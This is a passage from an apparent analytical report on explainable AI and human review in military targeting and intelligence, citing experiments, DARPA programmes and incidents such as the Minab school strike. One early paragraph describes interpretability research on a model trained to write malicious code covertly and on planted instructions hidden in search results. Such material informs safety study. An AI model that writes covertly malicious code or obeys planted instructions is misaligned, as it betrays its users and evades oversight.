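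lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where h is the internal state, J is the averaged effect for that layer, and W is the table that the model itself uses to convert its final state into a score for every token. The function norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging matters because it picks out ideas that the model is generally ready to express, whether or not it expresses them this time.

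When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it only counted, but the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In other tests, the model read search results containing planted instructions, and the lens showed that it had internally flagged them as suspicious. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". When they suppressed these internal signals, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning, so the signals seem to contribute to that reasoning.

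An intelligence agency could use such a lens to look for things missing from a chain of thought. If the word "colonel" ranked highly while the model was writing about antennas, the analyst would know what to remove from the file before asking again. The word alone wouldn't prove that the colonel's opinion had decided the answer. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it finds only ideas that correspond to a single token, its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise, and it can't read most of the model's internal features.

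Both methods need access to the model's internal workings. An army that rents a closed model can ask the supplier to run them, but it would have to trust the supplier's results unless the contract gave the army's own testers access.

### What each method could offer the people who need explanations

How useful each method is depends largely on how much checking the recipient can do.

| Recipient | From an image detector or scoring system | From a language model |
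|---|---|---|
| Operator | A saliency map to show which part of the picture to enlarge, or a prepared counterfactual such as "no flag without the trees" | A chain of thought as a list of claims to check |
| Commander | The testers' summary of what the detector relies on and where that has misled it | A second answer produced without the opinions in the file |
| Legal adviser | The rules themselves, if the model is simple enough to read, or else Shapley values for each source of information, checked by removing that source | The full chain of thought, and any change in the answer when staff remove a report |
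| Tester | Surrogates for finding suspicions, counterfactuals for checking them, and training runs with the target blanked out | Hint experiments with military files, circuit tracing and the Jacobian lens |
| Investigator | Reruns of the saved picture on the saved model, with one thing changed at a time | The stored chain of thought, repeated reruns, and circuit tracing for the most important answers |

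The operator is most exposed to a plausible but unfaithful explanation because she has no time to test it. A saliency map can safely prompt her to look more closely at the pipe, but Rudin's husky example shows why she shouldn't treat it as proof that the detector is working properly. The tester can use much less reliable methods because he can check every suspicion on the system itself. A traveller turned away at the border can't run any tests, so a scoring model simple enough for an official to read out to her would serve her best.

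A language model is harder for the investigator to rerun than a detector. The program that picks each token usually does so partly at random, so the same file can produce different answers on different runs. She would have to run the model perhaps a hundred times with the colonel's note and a hundred times without it, and compare how often it called the compound a command post. She could do that only if someone had kept the exact prompt and the supplier could still run the same version of the model.

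## Whether explanations improve human decisions

An explanation can be entirely faithful without improving its reader's decisions. Armed forces need explanations to support appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It is easier to measure a user's trust (belief that the system will do its job), satisfaction (opinion of the explanation) or acceptance (how often they agree with the output), but all three can rise while the user's decisions get worse.

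Suppose that a system nominates 100 targets, 90 of them right and 10 wrong. If a reviewer accepts a proportion *a* of the right ones and *b* of the wrong ones, the share of her accepted targets that are right is

90a / (90a + 10b)

| | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Share of accepted targets that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 80% (72 targets) | 80% (8 targets) | 90% |
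| Explanations that persuade her | 95% (85.5) | 95% (9.5) | 90% |
| Explanations that help her tell right from wrong | 90% (81) | 40% (4) | about 95% |

In the first two rows, *a* and *b* are equal and cancel out, so her review does not change the accuracy of the accepted set. The persuasive explanations make her agree more often, and she may well like the software better, but she now accepts an extra 1.5 wrong targets per hundred. In the third row, the number of wrong targets falls by half. An evaluator who recorded only how often she agreed would prefer the second row.

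### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA had this distinction in mind when it set up its explainable AI programme, XAI, which ran from 2017 to 2021. The programme was meant to help users understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them effectively. Gunning and Aha describe its design in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019). Eleven teams built systems that could explain themselves. Some altered neural networks so that they learned features with a recognisable meaning, some used models that are easier to read, and some built surrogate models to explain opaque ones. A twelfth team worked on psychology. According to Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, his group in that team had the job of formulating psychological models of explanation and presenting them to the AI researchers. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent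 evaluator.

The teams worked on two kinds of problem. In data analytics, an analyst decides which of the items found by the software to report or pursue, as in Gunning's example of the two trucks. In autonomy, an operator reviews what a drone or vehicle did on a simulated mission and decides which future tasks to give it. Three teams worked on both, three on autonomy only and five on analytics only.

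The evaluation plan had four conditions. People would do a task with the explaining system, with the same system but no explanations, with partial explanations, and with a good conventional system that could not explain itself. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of the explanations. Including the conventional system shows whether the designers gave up accuracy to make their own system explainable, in which case users might do better with the conventional one.

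Following Gunning's plan, the evaluators measured users' satisfaction, understanding, performance and reliance separately. The psychologists thought that a good explanation improves understanding, which in turn improves performance and reliance. But any of these steps can fail. In the slide presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek, the programme's second manager, describes a study of radiologists who used software that detects collapsed lungs. The software explained its decisions by showing examples from its training. The radiologists became better at predicting the software's answer than at predicting whether the patient had a collapsed lung.

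About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, and the other 10,800 did the tasks on their own, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Most of the evidence therefore comes from unsupervised people with little at stake.

According to Turek, users preferred systems that explained their decisions to those that gave only decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, and especially so in unusual cases, but the mental effort of interpreting them could make people do worse. Turek gives no sizes for these effects, so it is hard to know how far to rely on them. He also reports that users trusted a self-driving car much more when they could give it advice in words than when it only gave explanations.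 That finding is about trust, although he says the advice also made the car safer.

When the programme ended, its managers and evaluator counted better experiments and a public collection of software among its successes. They also had evidence that explanation could make the AI more accurate. One technique checked whether a classifier was using the kind of evidence it had learned from, and raised its accuracy at telling similar aircraft apart from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent. The psychologists were supposed to produce a computational model of explanation, but this proved too ambitious and they produced descriptive models instead. The managers also dropped a plan to test the teams on common problems, because they thought they would learn more from a variety of tasks. This was reasonable, but made it harder to tell which method was best. They concluded that there was no universal solution, and that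 the field still lacked well-established measures of whether an explanation works.

Few researchers outside the programme seem to have adopted its experimental approach. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* reports that developers have tested very few explainable systems on people. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) found that explanations did not help in detecting fraud or in matching scientific papers with reviewers.

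### After-action review for AI

In *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe how their DARPA team at Oregon State University gradually lost confidence in ordinary explanations over a series of studies. In the first, 124 people watched an AI play a simple tank game and tried to predict each of its 14 decisions. One group got no explanations, one got saliency maps, one got bars showing the rewards the AI expected from each move, and one got both maps and bars. Only the group with both described the AI's workings significantly better than the group with no explanations. Predictions were erratic in all four groups, and participants showed no sign of improving with practice. In a later study with 69 people, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warn that the traditional way of scoring such predictions can mislead.

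The team eventually decided that users were spending too much effort working out how to use the explanations. To reduce that effort, it adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s. After an exercise, soldiers and a facilitator discuss what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and what to do differently. The Oregon version applies the same questions to individual decisions by an AI.

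*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested the AAR/AI review method on 65 people who had played strategy games but never studied AI. They watched an AI lose a simplified battle in StarCraft II and looked for flaws in its reasoning at two points in the game. All of them predicted the AI's move, watched it, and then saw the same diagram of the moves the AI had considered, the results it expected and its estimated chance of winning. The 33 people in the review group also had to write down why the AI acted as it did and what they would change. They had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and could label the problems they found. The other 32 could move around the diagram as they liked.

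| Average per person | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten real flaws found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a real flaw | 18% | 12% |

A larger share of the review group's reports were correct, so the group didn't find more real problems just by reporting twice as many. Its odds of finding any particular flaw were nearly six times higher. Both groups saw the same explanations, so the experiment shows the value of reading them in a disciplined way, not whether people do better with explanations than without them.

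Even with the review, people missed more than three quarters of the flaws, and over four fifths of their reports were wrong or beside the point. Khanna and colleagues had exaggerated the flaws that were too small to notice easily, and had told everyone that the AI would lose. Participants also had between 10 and 40 minutes for each of the two decisions, after a tutorial of at least half an hour. A tester or an investigator could work like this, but not the operator who has only a minute to consider her lorry.

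### When people accept wrong advice

Explanations can also do harm. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school entrance test questions with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, as in the second row of the reviewer's table. In another experiment, 136 people answered questions with an AI's help and found heat maps drawn by humans more helpful than those computed by software. But people who trusted the model and its explanations more tended to do worse, and an explanation that looked helpful could lower performance when it supported a wrong answer.

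This seems to conflict with Turek's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. A likely reason is that wrong answers come with different kinds of explanation, and an explanation exposes an error only if the operator knows something that conflicts with it. If she reads that the detector flagged the lorry because of the trees, she will probably think this a silly reason and look again. If she reads "long cylinder on the back", she can see the cylinder and becomes surer of a mistake she might otherwise have questioned.

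Advice can strongly influence people even when it comes without an explanation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy was about 80 per cent when the suggestions were right and between 20 and 45 per cent when they were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

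An AI's good track record may make this worse, which is a problem wherever a person is supposed to catch its remaining errors. In another experiment described there, recruiters with a high-quality AI read applications less carefully than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one, and performed worse.

### Tests with a military task

The largest of these experiments on a security task tested advice without explanations. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked whether each aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestions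 were right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, those who knew least about AI changed their answers in about 20 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for people with a little more knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this to mean that beginners distrust the AI, people with slight experience rely on it too much, and experts know when to question it.

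However, the curve shows how ready people were to switch, and they should switch when the suggestion is correct. A fall from 25 to 16 per cent could mean that experts resisted bad advice or that they ignored good advice. Participants also identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, with no time limit, when guessing would have averaged 2.5. People who do little better than guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser that has supposedly been extensively tested and trained.

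Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets, who did the task in May 2025, were less likely to rely too heavily on an algorithm or dismiss it too readily, and their trust was better calibrated. This is encouraging, since armies can train people. But fewer than half of the cadets who were invited completed the survey, and perhaps those were the more careful ones. Kahn and colleagues say that they cannot prove the training was responsible. The survey also took only twelve minutes, so it is weak evidence of how people would perform ten hours into a shift.

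### Whether a person and an AI do better together

The usual case for keeping a person in the process is that two judges are better than one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by pooling 106 experiments. They used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the team − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

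Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Teams did better than either partner when the human was the better judge (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that teams lost most in tasks that required a decision and gained in tasks such as writing. It also notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023.

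The finding has since reappeared. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same group, covers 1,955 results and puts the gain of human-AI teams over people alone at 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, teams fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Results vary greatly, and about 93 per cent of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so these averages are a poor guide to how a particular targeting cell will perform with a particular detector.

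These figures do not justify removing the reviewer. Average scores usually count every mistake equally, while a commander might gladly give up a few correct nominations to avoid one strike on a school. The law and military policy also give people duties that remain however accurate the system is. But the figures undermine the assumption that requiring human approval is enough to make a system safer. The reviewer must also have information the AI lacks or be better at spotting certain mistakes.

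### The Patriot shootdowns and other cases from war

In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in the Gulf mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. In April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

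An on-screen explanation might not have saved the Tornado. It could have correctly shown that the object was flying like an anti-radiation missile and had not answered the battery's electronic identification signal, but both facts supported the wrong conclusion. Knowing that friendly aircraft sometimes fail to answer would have been more useful to the crew.

Crews can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues describe the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner as a case of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output in favour of one's own worse judgement. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it. Making operators more suspicious of machines would not have helped in this case.

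There is much less evidence about today's decision-support systems. Manson's army targeter accepted one Maven suggestion after another. He may have been failing at his job, or the suggestions may have been good, and his acceptance rate can't show which. If 90 per cent of suggestions are right, someone who accepts them all will be right 90 per cent of the time, and may not hear of a mistake for weeks, if ever.

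Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected fighters in Gaza, said reviewers had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues believe that claim was probably wrong, and that the way Israel used the system reflected the levels of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If so, giving reviewers more time would have solved only part of the problem, because the commanders had already decided how many wrong names would reach the reviewers.

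### What time pressure does

Checking a recommendation means finding other evidence, comparing it with the output and deciding which to believe. Someone without time for this can only follow the machine or her first impression, and an explanation gives her more to read. Horowitz and Kahn did not set out to test the link between time pressure and automation bias because they considered it well established. Their participants switched answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined less time with aircraft that were harder to see, so time pressure was not necessarily the cause.

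A review can quickly become a formality when time is short. Suppose the reviewer has 100 minutes for her 100 nominations, ten of which are wrong, and a proper check takes four minutes. She can check 25 and must accept the other 75 unchecked. If she picks the 25 at random, they will contain 2.5 wrong targets on average. Even if she rejects all of those and nothing else, 7.5 wrong targets remain among the 97.5 she accepts, so only about 92 per cent of the accepted targets are right.

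### Remedies

One remedy is to ask users for their own judgement before showing them the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think harder on 199 participants choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. An army that chose software by user satisfaction would probably reject the most effective designs.

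The Oregon team also had users predict the AI's move before seeing it, to stop them from passively going along with it. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the effect of this step separately. It can't explain the difference between the groups in the StarCraft experiment, because both groups made predictions. Predicting first is also harder in practice for targeting, because a reviewer can't form an independent view of a lorry she would never have noticed without the detector's box around it. She could still be shown the vehicle without its label and asked what it is.

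Some researchers would go further and have the software recommend nothing. Instead, the user proposes an answer and the system lists the evidence for and against it. For the lorry, it might list the long cylinder on one side, and the absence of escort vehicles and the building site down the road on the other. This should make it harder for her to accept a conclusion without thinking, but she would have more to read, and there is little evidence yet that it improves decisions under military conditions. The list would also be of little use if the evidence against her answer included only what the detector's designers had thought to include.

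In an experiment with 234 people, those who practised finding an AI's faults came to rely on it less overall but did not get better at telling its good advice from its bad. The Patriot accidents are a reason to teach operators how systems fail, and the West Point results fit the idea that instruction helps. But trainees may also need to see where a system succeeds, with successes and failures in roughly the proportions they will meet on duty. A course that covers mostly failures could teach them to ignore a system such as Aegis when it is right.

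The most promising remedy is probably to review a few decisions slowly and let the others go faster. If the reviewer spent her 25 checks on the most doubtful nominations, and these included six of the ten wrong ones, only four wrong targets would get through and about 96 per cent of the accepted set would be right, with no extra review time. This fits Turek's finding that explanations are most valuable in difficult and unusual cases. The gain depends on choosing the right 25, and mistakes the detector makes with high confidence will not be among the nominations marked as doubtful. Some checks should therefore be random, and some should go to the targets where an error would kill the most civilians, however high the system's confidence.

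To test whether explanations help reviewers catch errors, an army could plant target nominations that it knows are wrong, with a safeguard to stop anyone from acting on them. Airport security services already do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screener notices. With enough planted cases, a commander could estimate the share of wrong targets that reviewers accept, and compare it with and without explanations, or at the start and end of a shift.

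## Drawing on wider knowledge of the situation

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Within minutes it reported four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. No missiles arrived, and investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors.

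Petrov gave several reasons in later interviews. His training had taught him that an American first strike would be massive, so an attack with only five missiles made no sense. He knew that the satellite system was new and didn't fully trust it. The ground radars showed no missiles, though they could not detect one until some minutes after launch. He also said that he had never been certain and had put the chances that the alarm was real at about fifty-fifty.

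A detector that received only the satellites' signal could have used none of this, because the signal looked like a launch. Engineers could have connected it to the radars or given it a log of earlier faults, though a new system's log is short. Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve more than five missiles is harder to supply, because it depends on knowing how nuclear powers plan for war, which no sensor measures. That reasoning could also have misled him, since some strategists thought an attack might open with a few missiles aimed at command centres.

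Petrov drew on wider knowledge, which comes from beyond the immediate data. The fact that a building was a school last year is also wider knowledge, but forecasting that it will be empty by noon requires a world model. Software can get wider knowledge from a language model's training, from documents it looks up when someone asks a question, or from a structured store of facts.

### What a language model absorbs in training

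A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. If thousands of web pages mention that Bandar Abbas is an Iranian port, the model will usually complete "Bandar Abbas is a port in" with "Iran". It also picks up a lot of background knowledge that nobody would think to enter in a military database, such as what a drainage pipe looks like or that Iranian children go to school on Saturdays.

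But the model's knowledge stops where its training data ends. It also has no recorded source or date. The weights blend millions of documents, so an analyst can't look up which of them an answer came from. The model also learns rare facts much less reliably than common ones. A warehouse in a small town may appear in two documents, and when someone asks about it, the model may give details that are usually true of warehouses.

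OpenAI researchers argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual tests make this worse. These tests give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing. The researchers compared two of the company's models on short factual questions without web access. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined 1 per cent. The newer one, a small version of GPT-5, answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined 52 per cent. A ranking by correct answers would put the older model first, although an intelligence agency would be much better off with the newer one.

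### Documents that the software looks up

Retrieval gives a model documents to work from at the time of the question. A program first cuts a collection of reports into passages. A second neural network converts each passage into a list of several hundred numbers, or a vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When an analyst asks a question, the network converts that too, and the program compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector d:

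similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The program puts the highest-scoring passages, perhaps ten, into the prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer, usually with a citation after each claim.

Retrieval can supply this morning's report to a model that finished training a year ago, and the analyst can read the cited passage. However, the formula measures only how well a passage matches the question, not how old it is or whether anyone trusts its source. If an analyst asks what military activity takes place at a site, a detailed 2018 report on the garrison will probably score higher than a recent note about a playground there. The model then answers without the note, and nothing in the answer shows that the note exists.

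### Knowledge graphs, ontologies and rules

A knowledge graph stores facts as short statements that link two things, such as "Building 14 is used as a vehicle workshop". An ontology defines the kinds of things and links that the graph may contain. A program can answer a question by following the links, and it can list each link it used. It can also apply rules, such as one requiring a second review for any site within 200 metres of a school.

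The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies much of the American military's information on foreign forces, has worked on such an ontology. A blog post by the consultancy Semantic Arts, *A Knowledge Model for Explainable Military AI*, describes the work of Forrest Hare, a retired Air Force targeting officer. His model extends a standard ontology of about thirty very general classes and gives everything a position in space and time. It treats a "site" as a strictly defined location, so the place can keep its identity while the buildings and their occupants change. Without such definitions, Hare says, the computer cannot understand what is in the agency's databases, "and that's why it's a dumpster fire." He also argues that a commander must be able to learn why an intelligence team reached its conclusions. The post gives no measurements of how well the model works.

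The drawback of a graph is that somebody has to enter the facts, and a missing fact looks much the same as a negative one. If a planner asks for all schools within 200 metres and the program finds none, there may be no school there, or there may be one that nobody entered.

DARPA has therefore funded several attempts to fill knowledge bases using learned models. AIDA (Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives) began in the late 2010s. Its systems read text, pictures and video in several languages and turned them into a graph that could hold conflicting accounts side by side, each with its sources. One test topic was the shooting down of Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, which Russian and Ukrainian media explained in incompatible ways. GAIA, a system from the University of Illinois and its partners, ranked first in the 2019 evaluation by the American standards institute NIST. Even so,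 on questions that required linking several facts, a little under half of the answers it returned were correct, and it found only about a fifth of the correct answers.

KAIROS, which DARPA announced in 2019, added schemas, or patterns of events that usually go together. The schema for a roadside bombing might include buying materials, assembling the device, transporting it and detonating it. If reports mention the first two steps, software can look for evidence of the third. In 2021, a KAIROS team published RESIN, a system that built a timeline from English and Spanish news, speech, pictures and video, then matched it to a library of schemas. People had curated the library by hand, so the system depended on whether they had thought of the right pattern.

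DARPA's ANSR (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning) programme goes furthest in joining Launchbury's first two waves, handcrafted rules and neural networks, a combination engineers call neuro-symbolic. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* describes the programme's hypothesis that deep integration of the two will produce systems that cope with situations unlike their training data and supply evidence for trusting them. DARPA planned to test this by having an autonomous system build a picture of a crowded city, including who is friendly, hostile or neutral. The budget rose from $9.6 million in 2023 to $19 million in 2025, and DARPA asked for $4 million for 2026, probably because the programme was nearly complete. Vincent Carchidi, who wrote the article, takes ANSR as a sign that DARPA doubts neural networks alone will be enough. That seems a fair reading, although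 research agencies also fund many ideas that fail.

### A correct record that is eight years old

All of these methods can return outdated facts. Suppose a planner in 2026 asks about Building 14, an invented site in a foreign town. The record was accurate when an analyst created it, but it may not be now.

| Field | Bare record | Record with provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Army vehicle workshop | Army vehicle workshop |
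| Origin | | One satellite picture and one informant |
| Date of observation | | May 2018 |
| Last review | | March 2025, without new pictures |
| Later notes | | 2021: new wall, separate street entrance |

A language model given only the bare record would probably write "Building 14 is an army vehicle workshop." The citation would be correct, but the sentence might well be false. A model given the full record could write that the building was a workshop in May 2018, that nobody has confirmed this since, that someone saw a new wall and entrance in 2021, and that the planner should get a current picture.

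The older a record is, the more likely it is to be out of date. If 5 per cent of such buildings change use each year, the chance that one still has the same use after t years is 0.95ᵗ. After eight years this is about 66 per cent, so of 1,000 records that old, roughly 340 would be out of date.

The note from 2021 matters too. Suppose that 60 per cent of buildings that have changed use get a new wall and a separate entrance, compared with 10 per cent of those that have not. The chance that Building 14 is still a workshop becomes

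(0.66 × 0.10) / (0.66 × 0.10 + 0.34 × 0.60) ≈ 0.24

The rates are invented, and an agency would have to estimate real ones by checking a sample of old records against new pictures. But the planner started with a claim stated as fact and now has odds of about three to one against it.

The record needs both dates. If the software sorted records by last review, this one would look a year old, although the reviewer in 2025 had no newer evidence than the analyst had in 2018. The origin field lets a program count copied reports and their original as a single source. Without it, if three later reports all copied the claim about the workshop from this record, a model that retrieved all four documents might describe them as agreeing.

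This works only if the program passes the fields to the model and the model uses them. A stricter design would rely less on the model and exclude from nomination any site whose latest observation is older than a set limit.

### How often answers and citations are wrong

Researchers have measured how well public chatbots handle sources, mostly in journalism and medicine. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries check about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of answers. Some 31 per cent had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20 per cent had major accuracy problems, including out-of-date information.

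The Tow Center at Columbia University tested provenance more directly in March 2025 by giving eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asking for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60 per cent of 1,600 queries wrong, with error rates ranging from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3. A Stanford team checked whether cited pages supported the medical claims attached to them. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements had no support in the cited source, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one such statement.

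These tools are old for this field, and newer ones may do considerably better. None of the tests used intelligence reports, and a system that searches a small, well-kept collection should make fewer mistakes than one that searches the web. But even a low error rate can make it likely that a long document contains at least one mistake. If each of 20 claims in a briefing has a 95 per cent chance of being supported by its citation, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are supported is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

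Checking citations would also not have helped with Building 14, because the cited record fully supports the claim. This check tests only whether the model read the source correctly, so somebody still has to find out whether the source is right.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Pentagon investigators put the number of children killed at 123, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A UN fact-finding mission counted more than 150 dead, including adults. Iranian state media reported at least 168 dead children, a figure that CNN's Lyngaas repeated in May in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

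The Trump administration at first blamed Iranian forces. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran doesn't have. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, as having achieved nothing for human rights.

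The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials. The state of the inquiry is also unclear. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the main investigation had been complete for months, according to *Bloomberg назвало зависимость военных США от ИИ причиной удара по школе*, a summary by the Russian news site 72news.ru. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* still described the question as under investigation that month.

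Out-of-date information is the best-supported part of the explanation, because anyone can check some of it. The school's site had once been part of a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* gives the sequence. By 2017, commercial satellite pictures showed walls and entrances separating the school from the compound. Pictures from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. People reviewed the building in later years, but nobody updated the main database that planners use to develop targets.

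The analyst's tool had no link to that database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation, identifies the database as MIDB, a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement, MARS, is years late, and GAO had already criticised it in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the main one. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. Early in the inquiry, sources told CNN that Central Command had worked out the coordinates from old DIA intelligence, Military Times reported.

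The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when a football pitch was already visible from space, so the age of the imagery alone would not explain the mistake. Someone would also have had to miss what the images showed, or never compare them with the label in the database.

AI's role is less clear. In May, Lyngaas wrote that it was not yet known whether AI had played any part. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do in this case. The reports contain no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but does not establish that the school was one of them. Palantir said that it "is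 not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that review the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies, so at least some checking of this kind was technically possible. Whether it would have caught this mistake depends on what data it could reach. A program restricted to the main database would have found an entry for a naval facility and nothing to contradict it, though it could still have flagged the date.

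The officials also blamed decisions that had little to do with software. The order for an overwhelming opening attack left less time for checks, and Maven had reduced work on target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had cut the teams that map civilian life around targets, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

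A faithful explanation of why the site was on the list would probably have been only that the database listed it as a naval facility. This would have helped a reviewer only if it had included the age of the entry. Bloomberg reports that several targeting experts want targets checked automatically against public websites such as Google Maps, with any mismatch referred to a person. Such a check would be more useful for a school that operated openly than for a family that moved into an empty barracks last month.

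### The Chinese ship

The second case comes from a CNN exclusive, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Officials then took a closer look, discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo and called off the operation. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN's account comes from four anonymous sources. There is no official confirmation, as Central Command did not immediately respond to AFP's request for comment.

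Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarises CNN's account of what happened. Information about the ship's manifest came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. An analyst examined it with a chatbot, which combined public information with secret signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which recipients treated like any other. Two of the sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board and that military aircraft were already in the air.

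The summaries differ on who combined the sources. In the Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave the combined material to the chatbot. This affects the remedy, because engineers should examine the software's retrieval if it found the material itself, but should look first at how the model read the material if the analyst chose it. CNN could not find out what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. So it is also unknown whether the model misread a document, joined two unrelated facts or filled a gap from its training. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is that person's judgement of what a boarding would have led to.

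Reformatting the result was probably as harmful as the original error, because the standard layout looks the same whether an analyst has checked five sources or pasted in one answer. With a provenance field reading "cargo identified by a language model, no human check", every recipient would have known what officials discovered only shortly before the operation. The British rule that staff must label anything produced with AI is meant for such cases. US officials told CNN that there is no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Several sources added that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny.

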